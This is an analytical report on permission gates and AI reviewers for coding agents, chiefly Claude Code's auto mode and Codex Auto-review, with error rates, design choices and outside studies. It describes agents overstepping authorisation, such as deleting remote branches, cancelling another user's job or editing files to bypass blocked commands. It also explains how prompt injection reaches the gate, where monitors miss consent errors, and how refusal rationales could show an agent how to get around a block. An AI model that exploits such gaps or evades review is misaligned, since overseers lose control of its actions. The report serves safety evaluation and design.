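Recent experiments differ on how much a strict format hurts performance. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on problems in mathematics, science and logic, which the models answered either freely or in a format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data with a field name. With separate reasoning switched off, the six open-weight models (which anyone can download) lost 3.9 percentage points on average when the prompt asked for a format. They lost another 1.6 points when constrained decoding enforced it. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt merely asked for a format, although one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, another such format.

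*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy loss to enforcing the format. In its tests, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point loss in accuracy to a 3.4-point gain. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B. But *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that enforcement consistently improves results when the prompt asks for exactly the format the software enforces. In that case, the software removes only answers that would have failed anyway.

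The results are easier to reconcile if accuracy falls mainly because the model has to reason inside the required format. *Constrained Decoding* also found that reasoning within JSON can be worse than reasoning freely. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model solve the problem in ordinary prose and then put the answer into the format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the difficulty for very small models, which may need to write down partial results but have to fit them into field names and quoted strings designed for software.

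A one-word verdict contains no reasoning that has to fit the required format. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier experiments by Tam and colleagues in which strict formats tended to hurt open-ended reasoning but either left classification unchanged or improved it. A strict format therefore probably does little harm to evaluators that reason before filling it in. Still, one model lost 25 points, which is a good reason to test the intended evaluator with and without the format enforced.

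### A readable answer can still be wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on filling in JSON. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Using software to enforce the schema, which the researchers tried with three of the models, changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

A valid but wrong answer is more dangerous in a gate than an unreadable one, because the software can block the action when it can't read the answer. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) give an example in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, a study in the journal *Algorithms*. They worked with a contact-centre company on software that sets up accounts for new employees. For each person, a language model chooses how much checking the request needs: standard, enhanced or human approval.

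The company's policy sets a minimum level:

- Human approval is mandatory for anyone with high data access who is also a manager, an executive or a contractor.
- Everyone else with high data access, and every other contractor, needs at least enhanced checks.
- The remaining employees need only standard checks.

The company supplied 166 synthetic employee profiles that it considered realistic. Of these, 43 required human approval. The prompt included an instruction to prefer conservative choices when someone had elevated data access, but it didn't include the policy. The model had to return JSON with its choice, a confidence level and a reason. If the choice wasn't on the list of allowed choices, or a field was missing, the software applied the policy.

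Qwen2.5, with 7.6 billion parameters, chose enhanced checks instead of human approval for all 43 people who needed approval. Its accuracy on whether human approval was needed was still 74.1%, because it was right about the 123 people who didn't need it. Invalid answers were too rare to explain the failure. In one printed example, with a stated confidence of 0.85, the model's output listed the person's role, seniority and data access as reasons the case was risky. The model then chose enhanced checks, with the explanation that they would add controls "without requiring further human approval".

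Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, made the opposite error and requested approval for 10 people who didn't need it. All 43 sensitive cases reached a person. The model referred 41 of them, and the software applied the policy to the other 2 because the model's answers were invalid.

Pacella and colleagues then added a fixed rule after the model's answer. If the three options are in order from least to most cautious, the software carries out

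final choice = max(model's choice, policy minimum).

With this rule, all 43 sensitive cases reached a person, whichever model was in use. The formula guarantees this, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't measure the models' judgment. The rule can only make a choice more cautious, so Llama 3.1 still sent 8 people for approval they didn't need.

The prompt didn't tell Qwen2.5 that this combination of facts required a person, so the model could call a case risky and still choose enhanced checks without contradicting itself. The reason also came after the choice in the JSON, so it could not have changed the choice. Pacella and colleagues didn't test a prompt that stated the policy, or one that asked for the reason first, and either might have reduced the failures. The experiment gives auditors grounds to treat a sensible account of the risk as weak evidence that the decision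 was right.

In one run with Qwen2.5, the rule raised 143 of the 166 choices, including 100 from standard to enhanced, so the model's own choice stood in at most 23 cases. Pacella and colleagues concede that a program with no language model would have applied this policy perfectly. They present the case as a stress test for systems where the rules settle only some decisions and leave the rest to the model.

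A gate for a coding agent could work the same way, with its verdicts ordered from least to most strict as allow, ask the user, block. A rule making "ask the user" the minimum verdict for any deletion on a shared server would have stopped the "clean up old branches" command from running without the user's knowledge, whatever verdict the evaluator gave. But deletions can be hard to recognise. The onboarding software had validated fields for seniority and data access, whereas a shell command may run a script that contains a deletion.

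Temporal's recipe applies a similar rule to messages. The model labels an advertisement "safe", but the software blocks it because it contains an email address. The record includes both the model's reason and the rule's, so an auditor can see that the two results differed. The rule would also block a harmless message that contained an email address.

### Advice in a valid field

OpenAI's guide shows a format for gpt-oss-safeguard with five fields: whether the content breaks the policy, the category, the relevant rules, a confidence level and a rationale. A schema can restrict the first four to fixed lists of values. The rationale is free text, so in the branch example the evaluator could write "this would have passed if limited to local branches", which gives the agent a counterfactual in a field meant for a reason. The category field could hold the same kind of text unless the schema lists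 the permitted categories.

The judge's rationale may also be untrue. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented policy that differs from the policy it was given. If the rationale repeats the invented policy and the agent obeys it, the agent follows a rule that isn't in the actual policy.

A developer can avoid both problems by sending the agent only the verdict and saving the rationale in a log for auditors. A length limit helps less, since even one sentence can name the next command to try. Some designers want the agent to have more than a verdict. Codex's reviewer deliberately passes its rationale to the agent, while other systems have the evaluator choose its advice from a fixed list, so people can check every possible message in advance.

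## A one-word verdict on a stripped transcript: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a gate approves tool calls instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview, and it became generally available in July. According to Anthropic, users had been accepting 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for users who had turned the prompts off entirely, and concedes that the gate is arguably a step backwards for developers who read every command carefully.

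Anthropic says an agent might take a dangerous action because it goes further than the user wanted, misjudges what a command will affect, follows injected instructions, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the gate for the first two because its internal tests had produced examples of both.

### How one command gets a verdict

In the branch example, the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tries to delete a batch of remote branches. In the system Anthropic described in March, Claude Code first checks each tool call against a list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, and any rules the user has written to allow particular commands. A call that matches the list or a rule runs immediately. Auto mode suspends rules that would permit almost any code, such as one that allows every Python command, but keeps narrower ones.

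Those narrower rules can still be too broad. The usual command for deleting a remote branch begins with "git push", so a user who had allowed every command beginning that way would have let the deletion through without review. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through, and describes a setting that suspends the user's allow rules for shell commands so that the gate reviews nearly all such commands.

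Claude Code also allows edits to files inside the project directory without sending them to the gate. Reviewing them would slow down routine coding, and users can inspect the changes through version control. Everything else goes to the gate, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the machine.

At launch, the gate was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The command runs if the answer is "no", but if it is "yes", the model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second verdict is final. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the server can reuse most of its work from the first reading. Most actions pass the first check, so the model seldom has to write out its reasoning.

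Anthropic says the gate would block the branch deletion. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only local branches.

### How the gate reads a request as consent

The gate's prompt is a fixed template, with three slots that users could edit at launch. It instructs the model to judge what a command would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should evaluate the script's contents, and it should treat a chain of commands as one action. The prompt also instructs the model to check the block rules first, then the exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the action.

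The slots contain the policy:

- The environment slot lists the repositories, domains and storage that count as trusted. By default this is only the repository the user is working in.
- The block rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, such as overwriting a repository's history, disabling logs, searching for usable passwords, and deploying to production.
- The exceptions permit harmless actions that technically match a block rule, such as installing packages that the project already declares.

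Users write these entries as ordinary sentences, so the model has to interpret the policy as well as the command. Pacella and colleagues instead applied a fixed rule after their model answered.

Auto mode's rules on consent treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised cancelling a job, but the agent had chosen which one. Anthropic's policy is to block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

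### What the gate reads and what it misses

At launch, the gate read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removed all tool output and all of the agent's prose, including its descriptions of its tool calls.

Anthropic removed the agent's prose because it could mislead the gate. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch was definitely its own, and the gate might accept the claim. Anthropic also removed tool outputs because they are the usual route for prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some website, and the agent obeys. The gate never reads the file, but the call shows the agent sending passwords to a site the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block it.

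The agent still reads the file, so a separate probe scans tool outputs first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. An attacker has to evade the probe and then make the agent request an action that the gate, which does not receive the attacker's text, will judge both safe and wanted.

In Anthropic's tests, the gate did worse on real cases of overreach when it could also read the agent's prose and the tool outputs. Anthropic guesses that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. When the gate read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either variant.

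The main drawback of removing tool outputs from the transcript is that the gate often can't determine where a parameter came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's own jobs or made it up. The list would show which, but the gate doesn't see it because it is a tool output. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for resistance to injection.

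Commands with hidden effects cause a similar problem. The gate can read a script that the agent wrote during the session, because writing it was a tool call. If the script was already in the project, the gate may see little more than its name. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples in which auto mode, with a substitute model as its gate, allowed the exact command that the user had requested, but the command did more than the user knew. In one, a compiled deployment tool also replaced a source file with a single comment. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables.

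The system proposed in *Shall We Approve?* runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the approver a short report of what changed. With that report, the approver blocked both commands. The agent then copied the files itself in the first case, and in the second it backed up the database and ran only the update script. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of the run. Such a report may contain far less hostile text than full tool outputs, although file names and changed lines can still carry some.

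### Hand-offs to other agents

Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a subagent, which is another agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be. A gate that read only the subagent's transcript would therefore treat the main agent's instructions as the user's. If the main agent told a subagent to delete twelve remote branches, the deletion would look authorised even if the user had never asked for it.

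The gate therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user said. It also reviews each of the subagent's actions, and then the whole record when the subagent finishes, because the subagent may have read an injection along the way. If this last review finds a problem, the software adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers the report. By then the subagent's actions have run, so the warning can only affect what the main agent does next.

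Anthropic's current documentation describes the same three checks, and adds that the gate now reviews messages between agents before delivery.

### After a refusal

After a refusal, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. At launch, Anthropic wrote that the agent also received the reason for the refusal. In most sessions, that reason is now only the name of the rule.

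Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. At the launch false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of three unrelated false alarms in a row is about 6 in 100 million. Three refusals in a row usually have a common cause, such as an agent that keeps trying variants of one command or a gate that doesn't recognise a company's server. The limit of twenty catches an agent that mixes refused commands with permitted ones, but at the same false-positive rate, false alarms alone could trigger it after about 5,000 reviewed actions.

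In March, Claude Code ended runs with no user present when they reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the refused action still doesn't run. This prevents a misconfigured gate from ending a long job, but it also lets an agent keep trying to get around a block.

Claude Code blocks an action when the gate gives no usable verdict, so some refusals involve no judgment. According to Anthropic's error guide, this also happens when a separate safety filter rejects the gate's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then tells the agent that the refusal doesn't mean the action was judged unsafe, and leaves it out of both counts. When the transcript is too long for the gate and can't be shortened, Claude Code asks the user if the session is interactive.

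A developer who counts every blocked action as a success can badly misjudge a gate. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one small model that had to give its findings and evidence in a fixed structure. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but 58 were stopped only because the model's answers were unusable, and only 10 of 80 permitted operations ran. When the software enforced the format, still no forbidden operations ran, and 71 of the permitted ones did.

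### The launch results

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
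| Leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The gate blocks an action only if both stages object, which explains why the two error rates move in opposite directions. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of acceptable actions that each stage objects to, where f₂ counts only those that reach the second stage. Let m₁ and m₂ be the corresponding shares of dangerous actions that each stage lets through. Then

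false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

false-negative rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With the launch figures, f₂ is about 4.7% and m₂ about 11%. When the model reasoned, it released about 95% of the first filter's false alarms, but also about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. It released about one in 25 of the synthetic leaks that the filter had stopped.

A second reviewer that can only refuse has the opposite effect. Jing and colleagues placed gpt-oss-safeguard after a general-purpose model and ran an action only if both approved. Out of 1,215 requests, the second model blocked the only one that the first had wrongly approved, but it also refused 171 permitted requests that the first had allowed.

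The 17% is very uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases. Nine misses give 17.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. The interval for the first filter's 6.6% is about 2% to 17%. That rate corresponds to 3.4 of the 52 cases, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs. The second stage can't catch anything the first has released, so adding it could only raise the miss rate or leave it unchanged, and 52 cases give only a rough idea of the size of any increase. The leak figure is more precise, with an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%, but it was measured on generated attacks.

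The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first filter, which may make the filter's rate look better than it would on new cases.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose the gate reviews 10,000 actions and 20 of them are dangerous. The 20 is invented, but the other numbers follow from the launch rates.

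| | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 19 | 17 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 1 | 3 |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 848 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 2% | 29% |

The second stage avoids about 808 needless refusals and lets through two more dangerous actions. Most of the remaining refusals are mistakes. If the true miss rate is between 9% and 30%, two to six of the 20 dangerous actions get through.

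Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the three missed actions do. A false alarm usually causes one retry, because the agent gets the refusal and tries something else. A missed action might overwrite a colleague's work or delete a production database. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The same arithmetic makes refusal counts hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the gate is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 reviewed actions.

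### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had correctly identified the dangerous part of the action, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the gate counted this as approval for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. In other cases, the gate treated the user's approval of an earlier action as permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

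The user's words strongly influence the gate's verdict. *Ajar* (2026), a study of what agent defences leave open, made Claude Code propose particular tool calls by putting an instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing text. Auto mode gave mixed verdicts on these calls. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tested. This is partly how the gate should work, since a user who orders a specific action has usually consented to it. But users also paste in error messages, emails and tickets that other people wrote, and the gate might mistake an instruction in pasted text for the user's own.

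*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the gate on requests with unclear limits. Its 128 prompts covered four maintenance chores: deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each prompt had a fixed list of permitted targets, with similar-looking forbidden ones beside them. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a queue that also held other people's jobs. The agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, the same model Anthropic had named as the gate.

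The agent made 253 changes, and the gate reviewed 160 of them. Ninety-one of the reviewed changes went beyond what the user had authorised, and the gate allowed 64 of those (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable changes it reviewed (31.9%).

The other 93 changes were edits to files inside the project, which the gate doesn't check. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unauthorised, and none were blocked. Including these, 81.0% of all unauthorised changes took effect. Anthropic had exempted such edits because users can review them through version control, but that review comes too late if another program has already acted on the file.

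With the gate on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks at all.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also simulated the command-line tools, which probably made the agent resort to editing files more often than it would in real use. They ran each prompt once and had a model label the actions, though a person agreed with its labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The study shows that the gate can do badly on ambiguous requests, but it doesn't measure how common such requests are.

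The gate's errors in this experiment may have a different cause from the ones Anthropic described. Ji and colleagues found that unauthorised changes got through more often when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it described a wide group (77.6%). They suspect that the gate reacts to commands that look sweeping and doesn't check whether each target belongs to the user. The evidence is weak, because the mix of chores also varied with the kind of request, and the job-cancellation task on its own showed no steady trend. The gate often couldn't have checked ownership anyway, because a job's owner appears in the output of the command that lists the jobs, and the software strips that output.

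A stronger model or a better prompt could stop the gate from treating "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, because the gate already has the evidence it needs and only gives that phrase too much weight. If the transcript doesn't show who owns a job, the gate needs more information, and supplying it from tool outputs would reopen a route for prompt injection.

Jing and colleagues provide some evidence that models can judge consent well when they have all the relevant information. Each of their scenarios keeps the operation the same and changes only the permission. For instance, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after the delegation is withdrawn. On 160 such cases, half of them forbidden, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard made no mistakes. Other models did much worse, and Nemotron approved 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. But the successful models read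 a stated policy and a short list of evidence, whereas auto mode's gate has to find any sign of consent in a long conversation.

### What has changed since launch

Anthropic's documentation now sets a higher standard for consent. To lift a block, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. These rules address both mistakes that Anthropic found in March, but the gate's model may still misapply them.

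Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push". Such a limit should hold until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides that its conditions have been met. The gate's only record of the limit is the transcript, which it rereads at each check. When the software condenses a long conversation, it may drop the message that stated the limit.

The block rules are now either soft or hard, and consent or an exception can override only the soft ones. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the built-in hard rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending private data to outside parties. If the gate detects a leak, it should therefore block it even if it wrongly infers consent. This still depends on the model detecting the leak, so for actions that must never run, the guide recommends a separate mechanism that blocks matching commands before they reach the gate.

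The gate's input is no longer limited to user messages and tool calls. Anthropic's documentation lists these changes:

- The gate reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent also reads.
- Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the repository itself and tells the gate whether there is any such work.
- Developers can attach their own notes to a tool's result for the gate to read.
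- The software now leaves out read-only calls such as file reads and searches, so the gate has slightly less evidence of how the agent arrived at a command.

Anthropic added some of this context after outside testers found attacks that got past the gate. The repository check restores information more safely than passing on raw tool outputs would, because Claude Code runs the check itself and reports only whether certain kinds of work are present. Without the check, the gate had to guess whether a reset would destroy anything.

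CLAUDE.md is riskier because it can come from a downloaded repository and its text reaches the gate. Claude Code ignores auto-mode settings stored in a project's own directory, since a downloaded repository could include settings that grant it permissions. Anthropic's example of a CLAUDE.md instruction, "never force push", can only make the gate stricter. A file saying that the owner had approved all deployments would test whether the gate treats project instructions as consent.

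The transcript still lacks some useful evidence. For example, what the agent may send to a repository depends on whether the repository is public. If the agent runs a command to find out, the gate receives the command but not its output. The gate treats the repository as private unless the user has said that it is public or its address suggests so.

These descriptions apply to the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the actions as part of the agent's own model requests, and the gate may receive different input there.

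## A reviewer that explains its refusals: Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review, a gate for its coding agent Codex, in April 2026. The gate reads tool outputs, which Claude Code's auto mode strips from the transcript, and gives the agent a written reason for each refusal.

Before that, Codex users could either approve each action that left the sandbox or turn on Full Access, which removed the sandbox's limits. As a compromise, some users wrote rules that always allowed certain commands. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users whose rules allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program the agent might write. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

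### The sandbox decides what gets reviewed

In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit files in the project directory and run local commands, but it can't use the network. If it needs more than that, it requests an exception, and Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. The feature's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, lists the requests that go to this reviewer:

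- shell commands that need to run outside the sandbox
- network connections that the sandbox has blocked
- file edits outside the permitted directories
- calls to outside tools whose settings require approval
- visits to a new website in the agent's browser

Deleting remote branches requires network access, so the command in the branch example would reach the reviewer unless one of the user's settings already allowed it. But if the agent overwrote a day of unsaved work in the project directory, the reviewer would not be shown the action.

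The position of the boundary therefore matters as much as the reviewer's judgment. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own settings. Codex can view pull requests without review and connect to sites on a list of expected ones, while unfamiliar sites need approval and a few are always blocked. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to add narrow exceptions, such as one for a project's test command, before trying to make the reviewer more lenient.

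### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

*Add guardian approval MVP*, the March 2026 change that added the reviewer to Codex's public code under the name "guardian", shows how the software shortened the transcript. The software allotted 10,000 tokens to messages and another 10,000 to tool calls and outputs, so that a long output couldn't crowd out the user's words. It selected the user's messages first, then up to 40 recent entries of other kinds, and marked every cut.

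Until an April fix to OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*, the software replaced the whole transcript with a one-line placeholder if the user's messages alone exceeded their allotment. The notes to the fix give an example in which Codex asks to connect to example.com. Under the old code, the reviewer saw the address and that the sandbox had blocked the connection, but no evidence that the user had consented. With the fix, it also sees that the user asked Codex to find out why uploads to that site were failing and later told it to retry with network access.

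Tool outputs can contain facts that auto mode's gate has to guess, such as who owns job "abc123". The reviewer can also investigate for itself, for instance by checking what a folder contains before ruling on its deletion, but it rarely does so, according to OpenAI's documentation. In the March code, it ran in a read-only sandbox and could not request exceptions for itself.

Injected instructions can reach the reviewer along with the evidence. In the March version, the reviewer's prompt instructed it to treat the transcript, tool results and proposed action as untrusted evidence, not as instructions. The software also kept the user's and project's command rules out of the reviewer's session, because those rules could influence the reviewer or automatically approve its commands.

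The reviewer also reads any justification for the action that the agent includes in its request. A follow-up change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, kept this justification inside the record of the action, so the software no longer repeated it as the reason for a retry.

OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer less information for authorised cybersecurity work. Its guide *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to give a separate reviewer the exact action and "only the context needed to evaluate it". These developers have to build the reviewer themselves, because applications that use OpenAI's API don't get Auto-review automatically.

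### Separate roles, sometimes the same model

OpenAI argues for a second agent because an agent with a task to finish may treat the boundary as an obstacle. This argument doesn't require the second agent to be a different model. In April, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly. The March code also used GPT-5.4 when it was available, and otherwise used whichever model was running the agent, so that the gate wouldn't refuse everything. Anyone who ran Codex on GPT-5.4 therefore had the same model as agent and reviewer, in separate conversations.

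Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models did better in their tests at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended. Using the agent's own model as the reviewer could therefore improve the verdicts if it is the strongest model available, but the reviewer would then share any blind spots the agent has.

The follow-up change in March also gave the agent less information about its reviewer. OpenAI removed the text about the reviewer from the agent's instructions, so that turning the feature on would not change them. It replaced "Guardian rejected this action" with "This action was rejected". An agent that doesn't know whether a person or a model will read its request has less reason to tailor the request to a model.

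### From one risk score to separate judgments

The first reviewer had to return four fields: a risk level, a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale, and a list of evidence with a note on why each item mattered. None of them was a verdict. The software worked that out from the score:

approve if risk score < 80; otherwise deny.

The gate checked only the score, so an answer labelled "high" with a score of 79 would have passed. If the reviewer took longer than 90 seconds, crashed or returned unreadable text, the software filled in a score of 100, so the gate blocked the action.

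A single score has to combine the danger of an action with the strength of the user's consent. If a user explicitly ordered a force-push to a named branch, the reviewer could approve it only by scoring it below 80, and anyone who read the score later would see a command of moderate risk. The follow-up change removed the score from the user-facing message, leaving the risk level and the rationale, but kept the threshold.

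The format had separate fields by April, according to Vaughan's (2026) *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, a blog article about the records that Codex passes to other software.

| | First version, March 2026 | Format in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | low, medium or high, plus a score from 0 to 100 | low, medium, high or critical |
| User authorisation | no field | unknown, low, medium or high |
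| Outcome | computed from the score | approved, denied or aborted |
| Reason | rationale and list of evidence | rationale |

The new fields fit the policy OpenAI described in May, which lets the reviewer approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. If an agent tried to delete remote branches, the reviewer might return high risk, low authorisation and a denial. If the user had listed the branches and asked the agent to delete them from the server, the reviewer could still rate the risk as high but rate the authorisation higher.

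An auditor can then see whether the reviewer misjudged the risk or the authorisation. The auto mode misses that Anthropic examined usually happened because the judge accepted weak evidence of consent. In Codex's format, that error would appear as high risk with an inflated authorisation rating. People could measure how often it happens by labelling a sample of requests. The rationale would be harder to score because it is still free text.

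*guardian review TTFT plumbing and emission* (rhan-oai, 2026) describes the log entry that OpenAI collects for each review in its usage statistics. The entry holds the decision, the assessment fields and any technical failure, but omits commands, file paths and rationales to limit personal data. OpenAI can use these entries to count refusals, but it needs other records to tell whether a refusal was right. Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's machine by default.

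### After a refusal

At first, Codex's reviewer gave the agent something close to a bare verdict, a fixed message that cited "unacceptable risk". The rationale went into a separate warning meant for people who check the decision. OpenAI changed this within weeks. Vaughan reports that the rationale was added to the refusal message, and OpenAI's documentation now describes this as the normal procedure.

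The agent receives the rationale along with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect means. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. After a refusal in the branch example, the agent could list the remote branches and ask the user which to delete, but it shouldn't run the same deletion from a script.

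Codex ends the agent's turn (everything the agent does in response to one user message) after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals. If the reviewer repeatedly refuses two requests and then approves one, the agent avoids three refusals in a row but reaches the limit of ten on its 14th request. An agent could still continue indefinitely if every sixth request were refused, since any 50 consecutive reviews would include at most nine refusals.

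A timeout also stops the action, but Codex reports it separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The first version recorded a timeout as a high-risk denial with the maximum score, which would have distorted any count of dangerous requests.

The user can approve a refused action by picking it from a list. This allows one retry of that exact action, which goes back to the reviewer with a note of the user's approval. The reviewer can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

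### What a reason gives away

Codex recovers from more than half of Auto-review's refusals. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review refused seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

Much of this success may come from the explanation. If the reason given for refusing an upload is that it would send private files to an unknown site, the agent can save the files locally instead and tell the user where they are.

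An agent trying to complete the upload can also use the same explanation to learn where the boundary is. It could send the files to a site that the user mentioned in another context, or strip out whatever made them look private. Both responses would look like recovery, because the reviewer refuses one command, the agent tries another, and the work goes on. OpenAI's figure of more than half doesn't show how many of the new routes were safer and how many merely avoided the objection. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer, but they don't report how often it finds them.

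As with auto mode, anyone can read the default policy, so withholding the reasons for a refusal would hide only part of the boundary. A rationale also shows how the reviewer applied that policy in a particular case, and an agent needs this information to correct an honest mistake.

A wrong reason for a refusal can mislead even a cooperative agent. Vaughan illustrates the format with a sample refusal of a command that would add an account to an administrators' group. The stated reason is that the command modifies the file /etc/passwd, but group membership is stored in /etc/group. The refusal is sensible, yet an agent that took the reason literally might look for a way to add the account to the group without modifying /etc/passwd.

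A reviewer can catch a disguised second attempt more easily if it knows about the first. According to Vaughan, Codex clears the reviewer's history before each review so that earlier decisions don't affect later ones. The reviewer may still find the refusal in the agent's transcript, which includes tool results. This part of the design is changing. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November change titled "Reuse Guardian reviewer history for direct reviews".

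### Approval rate and recall

OpenAI published these results in April:

| Measure | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate on reviewed requests | Real requests from March 2026 that users had approved | 99.1% |
| Approval rate on all actions | Internal use, including actions inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Recall on overeager actions | Synthetic cases | 90.3% |
| Recall on prompt injection | Synthetic cases | 99.3% |
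| Recall on the hard part of MonitoringBench | Whole runs | 96.1% |

The approval rate shows how often the reviewer stays out of the way, while recall shows how many of the dangerous actions it stops.

A high approval rate on real requests is almost no evidence about recall, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 5 of the 720 reviewed requests are dangerous and the reviewer refuses 0.9% of the rest. The 5 and the weaker reviewer in the last column are invented.

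| | Recall of 90.3% | Recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Approval rate | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The weaker reviewer lets through five times as many dangerous requests and has the higher approval rate. If none of the 720 requests were dangerous, a refusal rate of 0.9% would produce six or seven refusals, and the snapshot has seven. The snapshot is therefore consistent with there having been no dangerous requests for the reviewer to stop.

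The 99.1% is also calculated as if the users' approvals were all correct. But Trębacz and colleagues say they built Auto-review partly because tired or inexpert users accept commands they don't understand. The reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the 0.9%, and some of the requests that both approved may have been unsafe.

The sandbox accounts for most of the 99.93%, because 9,280 of the 10,000 actions never reached the reviewer. If a stricter sandbox sent 5,000 of them for review, the same reviewer would score about 99.5%.

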